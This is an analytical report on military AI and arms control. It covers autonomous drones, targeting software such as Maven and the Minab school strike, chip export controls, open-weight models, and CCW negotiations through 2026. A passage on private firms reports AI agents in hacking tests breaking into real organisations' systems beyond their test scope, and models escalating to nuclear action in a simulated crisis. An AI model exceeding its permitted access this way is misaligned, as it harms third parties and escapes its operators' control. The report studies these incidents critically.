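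Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without the module, at a 15 per cent success rate, and $800 with it, at 75 per cent. The success rates come from people who build and use the drones, and nobody has tested them independently, but even a much smaller improvement would pay for the module. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit.

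Following a target that a person has found is much easier than finding one. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so need no radio. The cable limits the drone's range but keeps a person in control until the end of the flight.

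The evidence that drones in Ukraine select their own targets comes mainly from people with an interest in the claim. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The agency had examined captured V2Us, which carried a small Nvidia computer and navigated by comparing the ground with stored images. Captured hardware can show that a drone has the computing power to select a target, but not whether its crew let it do so on a particular flight.

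SIPRI lists autonomous weapon systems and drone swarms among the means of war that armed forces now use routinely. Routine use is clear for air-defence guns and for drones that finish an attack by themselves, but less certain for weapons that search a battlefield for people or vehicles. SIPRI also says states are moving towards autonomous drones that can perform several roles, so the number of states with such weapons is probably growing.

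Counts of drone purchases don't show how far military AI has spread, because they rarely record what the software can do. A dataset described by Small Wars Journal lists 1,959 military drones bought by 34 African states since 1980, more than half of them since 2020, and nine countries on the continent now make their own. Armed groups leave even fewer records. Fighters in Myanmar and the Sahel attack with modified commercial drones, and free software can fly such a drone to a given set of coordinates. But there is no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that chose its own target.

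### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on violations of the arms embargo on Libya. The panel said that in 2020, when forces backed by Turkey drove back Khalifa Haftar's army, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

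Many newspapers took this to mean that a robot had killed people autonomously for the first time. The panel had established that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo, but its report did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or give evidence that one had attacked in autonomous mode. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, and may have repeated the maker's advertising.

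STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had promoted the drone's ability to recognise targets. After the report appeared, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The company had a commercial reason to make both claims. An autonomous attack in Libya therefore remains possible but unproven. The drone's settings and the operator's records would have shown whether the attack was autonomous, but nobody has published them.

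### Software that recommends targets

Some military AI searches large amounts of intelligence and proposes targets without controlling any weapon, and people decide whether to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. If the officers are right, a person approved every attack but exercised very little judgement.

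The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. According to Pentagon figures, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

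American forces used Maven when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first-day figure averages to one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at the same time and had prepared some of the targets earlier, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

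#### The school in Minab

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

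In findings published in September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The school "was the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not missed a target next door, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found no sign of military use at the school. It also found that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to update and check its intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

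The evidence on Maven's part comes from an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Several newspapers have described its findings, but most rely on one Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, so their agreement adds little support. According to those officials, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts that some analysts had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. The order for an overwhelming first attack then left less time for checking, and the units responsible for protecting civilians, which had lost many of their staff, never reviewed the site.

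The officials also blamed excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. It has since built tools that look for such inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven previously lacked an adequate check, which fits the staff's account but does not show that the software malfunctioned.

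Some details are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, yet a commercial image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted play areas. The UN mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the officials Bloomberg cited do not seem to have mentioned. Both the old images and this intelligence could have played a part, and the full Pentagon report might show how. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

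The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this evidence shows an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says humans always make the final decision. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame because they had supplied Maven with old data. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated data itself violated the laws of war and could not be excused as a blameless mistake.

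People and software probably both contributed to the failure. A wrong database entry could have caused the same strike without Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. Maven seems to have made such an error more dangerous by letting planners approve far more targets in a day than they could check. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered this strike, because people approved the target and gave the Tomahawk its coordinates.

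Faster targeting has not brought a quick victory. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. But a government under attack will probably want software like Maven, since its rivals have it.

### Chips and the limits on supply

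Large AI models run in data centres full of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and both depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Few technologies have such a narrow supply chain. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of these chips to China, partly to keep them from its armed forces.

Since 2023 the main American test has been a score called total processing performance:

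score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,400.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule that would limit chip exports to most countries |
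| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 as well |
| May 2025 | It abandons the Biden rule just before companies have to comply |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, after deciding to take 25 per cent |

The H200 has the same score as the H100 and more memory, so in nine months the United States went from restricting a chip that scored 2,400 to considering sales of one that scored more than six times as much. Supplier clubs need members that agree on whom to refuse, and here the leading supplier's own policy was inconsistent. China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, to help Chinese chipmakers. In August 2026 Nvidia's forecast still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's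 AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Cases like this show that large diversions are possible, but they don't show what share the authorities catch.

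The controls have still had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Even so, Chinese companies have produced strong models, so the controls seem to have raised their costs and slowed them without stopping them.

#### Parts for drones

Limits on data-centre chips hardly affect drones. The V2U's small computers come from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, the fastest of which scores only about 1,100. American sanctions forbid their sale to Russia, but shops around the world sell them for a few hundred dollars, and Russia can buy them through other countries. The software is just as easy to obtain. Ukraine used the free autopilot program ArduPilot in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, when more than 100 smuggled drones attacked airbases deep inside Russia. SIPRI puts the reported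 damage at 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

YOLO, a program that recognises objects in video, has been free since the mid-2010s. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up this kind of research in 2020 because its military uses troubled him, but people who already had copies could keep using them.

China has more control over drone parts than the United States does. It makes most of the world's small motors, batteries and cameras, and most of the rare-earth magnets inside the motors. SIPRI reports that China has steadily tightened controls on exports of critical materials since 2020 and that several of the largest arms companies call this a major risk. A Chinese embargo could slow drone production everywhere, but China sells parts that reach both Russia and Ukraine and has shown little interest in stopping the trade.

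### Models that anyone can download

The companies behind the strongest language models keep them on their own computers and can cut off a customer. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

Estimates of how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, estimated a lag of around three months using an index that combines many tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (2025) put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026, Xiaomi said that its new open-weight model had scored 46.3 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6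 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58.

The gap may be wider for hacking. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest differences in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The result is a poor guide to the present gap, because the Center is part of a government that competes with China and both sides have since released much stronger models.

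A lag of a few months is short compared with the time governments need to negotiate a treaty. By the time states agree on a rule for a particular level of ability, models at that level may already be on thousands of private computers. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, which will exclude many armed groups but few states.

### What private firms hold

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this distinction from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with the leading AI companies. They also describe an experiment in which five ordinary commercial models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated the conflict, and most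 occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Because the models are now old and the crisis was simulated, the result is weak evidence of what a current system would do in a real command post.

Two incidents in 2026 are stronger evidence of what the companies' systems can do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

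Nobody ordered these attacks, and they had no military purpose. But armed forces and intelligence services pay specialists to break into networks in much the same way. Private firms therefore already have an autonomous capability with military uses, and they have sometimes failed to contain it.

#### Suppliers' own terms

Technology companies have sometimes refused military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for an early version of Maven. The Pentagon turned to other companies, including Palantir. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its terms in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

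Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models to control fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months for the Pentagon to replace them, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The attack on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

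Anthropic's terms did not forbid what Claude reportedly did in that war, because people approved the targets. The restriction on autonomous weapons may have delayed some uses, but a customer that can switch suppliers has little reason to accept it for long.

Such terms are even weaker for open-weight models. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back.

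## The diplomatic record on military AI

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to write an international text on them by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Governments have also passed UN resolutions and signed declarations on military AI, none of which is a treaty.

### From informal talks to eleven principles

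CCW members decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and held them each year from 2014 to 2016. They then created a group of governmental experts open to every member, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

By 2018, 26 countries supported a complete ban. Campaign coordinator Mary Wareham named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations (Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*).

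In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to such weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also check that new weapons are lawful and keep them away from terrorists. The principles are not legally binding and do not ban any weapon.

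At the 2021 review conference, the Red Cross and many governments wanted to begin work on a treaty, but members agreed only to continue talking. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted a treaty was needed, according to Reuters' sources cited in Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*.

### The elements of September 2026

In 2023 CCW members told the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" and left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years to work on a text by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

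Much of the argument was over single words that determine which weapons the text covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to delete it because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought adding "identify" could narrow the scope too much. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, contained both words.

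On the group's last day, 4 September 2026, In den Bosch explained how the group understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the test is what a weapon can do, not what its maker designed it for. The definition covers a weapon if people give it only a class of targets and it chooses among them, but not if it attacks a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. A drone sent to find any tank in a valley would therefore be covered, while one sent to attack a particular column of tanks would not. On this reading, the definition seems to cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which several armies already own.

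The group adopted its report by consensus that night, although American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt earlier in the day (Le Poidevin 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In den Bosch summarized the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said they require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and clear responsibility for its use, but he did not mention inspections.

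Consensus required concessions, and Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France listed several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

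Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that the word "must" refers only to duties each state already has. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Governments that want a treaty accepted the same text but regard it as a first draft of one.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to Reuters reporting in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing law covers autonomous weapons. For example, a commander who launches one in a crowded town when it cannot tell soldiers from civilians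 already breaks the law.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States wanted experts to spell out how existing rules apply and states to voluntarily share information about their practice. It regards human judgment and control as useful guidance but not as legal requirements in themselves. Israel questioned whether a general requirement of human control would apply at every stage from design to use.

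China supports new rules within the CCW if every member accepts them. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China little. India warned in September against stigmatising a new technology and said that states face different security conditions.

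Supporters of a treaty accept that the law applies but consider it too general. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know whom or what it will hit, or when and where. A soldier who drops his rifle and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, and the weapon would have to recognize the gesture. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. It would limit other autonomous weapons to certain types of target, places and periods, and require a way to switch them off.

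Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. It argues that armed forces are already using the technology while governments are still discussing it. Austria argues that without common rules, each state will interpret the law in its own way.

General rules of war already covered gas and landmines, but governments still wrote specific bans. One advantage of a specific ban is that outsiders can see whether an army used gas more easily than they can judge whether a commander took enough care. A ban on autonomous weapons would have less of this advantage because outsiders may be unable to tell whether the machine or its operator chose the target, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya showed. Supporters of a treaty have a strong case that the law is unclear, but a weaker one that a new rule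 would expose violations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and wanted to confine the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week, according to Al Bayan. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, suspended the opening session soon after it began. Some formal meetings were later cancelled because of procedural objections.

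Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan. But press reports confirm the outcome, and his record of the drafts is specific enough that other delegates could dispute it.

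| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028; a dozen states wanted to finish within a year |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
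| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

Members agreed after four in the morning on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both weakened the text during the week and that Russia made the last objections. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations.

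The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

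The new task goes a little further than the old one, because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than elements of one. But any member can still block its content or block making it binding. Even a protocol adopted in 2028 would not take effect immediately, because a CCW protocol needs 20 ratifications and then a six-month wait. The protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in the second half of 2031.

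### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority, so no single state can block one. Russia voted against its first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, but both passed, the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and the second a year later by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions.

In December 2025 a resolution asking CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The year before, the United States had voted in favour and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of American administration.

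In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The ICRC describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly normally votes on such resolutions in December.

These majorities overstate how many governments are ready to act. A resolution is only a recommendation, so a state can vote for one without accepting any limit on its own forces. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW members. That CCW count is still a large increase from September 2025, when 42 members made a joint statement to the same effect. The 42 included France, Germany and Pakistan, which have serious military interests.

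The Assembly has treated other military uses of AI separately from autonomous weapons. In December 2025 it voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges on them in Geneva in June 2026. SIPRI (2025) says states may be missing an opportunity to bring the two discussions closer together. A protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover targeting software such as Maven.

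### Declarations and national rules

The texts below are all outside the CCW. None forbids a type of weapon.

| Text | Main content | Whom it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training, a way to switch systems off | Nearly 60 states, without legal force | Each state checks itself |
| The Hague summit, 2023 | A general call for responsible military use of AI | About 60 states, without legal force | Nobody |
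| Seoul summit, 2024 | More detailed principles, including human responsibility | 61 states, without legal force | Nobody |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Twenty principles, including clear chains of command and testing | 35 states, without legal force | Nobody |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons | The American armed forces, as an order | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
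| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, without legal force | Nobody |
| US–Chinese AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Both governments | Nobody |

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The February text included human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the November version. The remaining commitments mostly describe what a careful army would do anyway, which probably helped to attract endorsements. They might still change practice in armies that have no testing rules of their own.

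The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at The Hague in February 2023, while Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States signed and China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed, and that neither the United States nor China did. Russia has endorsed none of the three texts. The REAIM process now concentrates on shared definitions and risk assessment, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, and some participants hope for a database of incidents.

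Support for the summits' texts therefore fell as the texts became more detailed. The change of American government probably explains this better than the wording does, since the United States also changed its vote at the UN. Either way, endorsements that a new administration can drop within a year are weak evidence of lasting restraint.

#### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It has more force than the declarations because it is an order. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing when, where and against what to launch the weapon, so a person need not approve each attack.

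Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand it. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including human-supervised guns that defend ships or bases against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

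The Pentagon can change the directive without Congress's consent, but it must report any changes to Congress. The directive was also the background to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon's own policy would have been the main limit on its use of Anthropic's models in such weapons.

#### Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two leaders had agreed on such a limit. They also promised to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear commitment required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer order a nuclear attack. It did not cover software that warns of attacks or recommends a response, and such software could mislead a president who still makes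 the final decision.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement, according to Reuters, referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures and do not limit any weapons. Unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the dialogue does not yet have detailed rules or a record of regular meetings.

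### Whether to leave the consensus forum

After the November conference, Løvold argued that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could use the General Assembly or hold a separate conference, as governments did for mines and cluster munitions. The Assembly decides by vote, and states without diplomats in Geneva can take part more easily. It can also discuss police use and armed groups, which the CCW mostly leaves out because it focuses on the laws of war. Ninety-six states attended the Assembly's informal talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025.

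The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty is a useful precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference that March. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including Russia and China. China joined seven years later, but Russia never has, and the United States signed without ratifying.

Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. This could get around a dispute over the mandate, but the convention's practice of consensus would probably apply to the protocol itself.

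The main objection to leaving the CCW is that a treaty without the leading military powers would not restrain them. India values the CCW because it includes those powers, and South Korea warned in September that separate efforts would be less effective. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them elsewhere. Experience with mines and cluster munitions supports the objection for major wars. But the CCW has not restrained the leading powers either, since they have accepted no new legal limit there after more than twelve years of talks.

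The choice is therefore between a treaty that binds willing states and a text that may bind nobody. The treaty's value would depend on which states joined. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one in November, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. It makes and uses large numbers of drones with some autonomy, so its membership would matter more than that of many states without such weapons. However, its attempt to suspend the mine treaty is a reason to doubt that it would accept strict limits during a war. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work for one that every member supported. Austria, Brazil and Mexico could begin a treaty without France or Germany, but it would then cover few of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

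## Comparative studies of what carries over to autonomous AI

The talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons. Many researchers worry more about general-purpose AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Negotiators and researchers both look to the same few arms control treaties for guidance, but rules for drones and rules for training language models would restrict different people and need different evidence.

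### Lessons for military AI

In 2019 Maas, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, drew lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons. He argued that norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions adopt them, and that organised groups of experts ("epistemic communities") can initiate arms control. He also warned that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complicated system combine in ways nobody foresaw, so he considers promises of meaningful human control largely inadequate. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, had the authority to override their computers but almost no time to do it.

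The usual example of expert influence is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. American scientists had argued at meetings with Soviet colleagues that such defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, so both governments had a financial reason to follow the scientists' advice.

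Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They point out that inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts from any country can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Nobody can yet examine an AI model's internal workings and prove to other experts how it would behave in a crisis. Arms control needs technical help with this problem, but the case for researchers to lead is weaker. Scientists helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, but the plan based on it failed because neither superpower would take the first risk.

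Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is impractical because AI is more like electricity than like a submarine. A promise of "no AI" would be as unclear as a promise in the 1890s to keep industry out of war. But governments of that period tried to regulate particular industrial products, sometimes successfully, so they think narrow agreements on especially dangerous uses of AI are possible. They also recommend patience, noting that the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

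For technology that is still changing, Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to write rules about a weapon's intended purpose, as in the ban on blinding lasers, because technical details soon become outdated. Compliance with such rules is hard to verify. They note that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one, so the intended purpose of military software is often the hardest thing for an outsider to see.

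#### A forecast of failure

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail even after governments understand the technology better. Military and civilian systems will look alike, so a rival would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. Because armed forces and companies will use AI almost everywhere, that access would expose too many other secrets.

Their history supports this forecast less than it seems to. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, from the 24 they studied, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They say including such technologies would have strengthened their results because no agreement limits them, but they also say states had little to gain from limiting them. The forecast therefore rests mainly on theory and on five episodes in the "dead zone", one of which concerns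 motor vehicles. Their data also show that a technology can change category, since rockets became easier to tell apart and drones became harder.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies the same theory to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could, at little cost, help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to separate civilian from military activity, although a data centre that runs climate models could also run war simulations. Drawing on the INF Treaty, he proposes limits on particular weapon platforms, among other measures. Hickey works for OpenAI, and such limits would burden arms makers more than companies that train models, but missiles are also much easier to count than models.

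### Lessons for AI in general

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements covering nuclear security, chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls. They conclude that an agreement on advanced AI would need strong verification, enough technical expertise to adapt quickly, and a larger say for the leading AI powers. The IAEA, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology.

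They also suggest that sharing the benefits of AI would attract members, as help with peaceful nuclear technology has done. This lesson may not carry over well, because such help also contributed to India's 1974 nuclear test. A shared AI model would be even harder to confine to peaceful work, since the same copy can be used for both civilian and military work without conversion.

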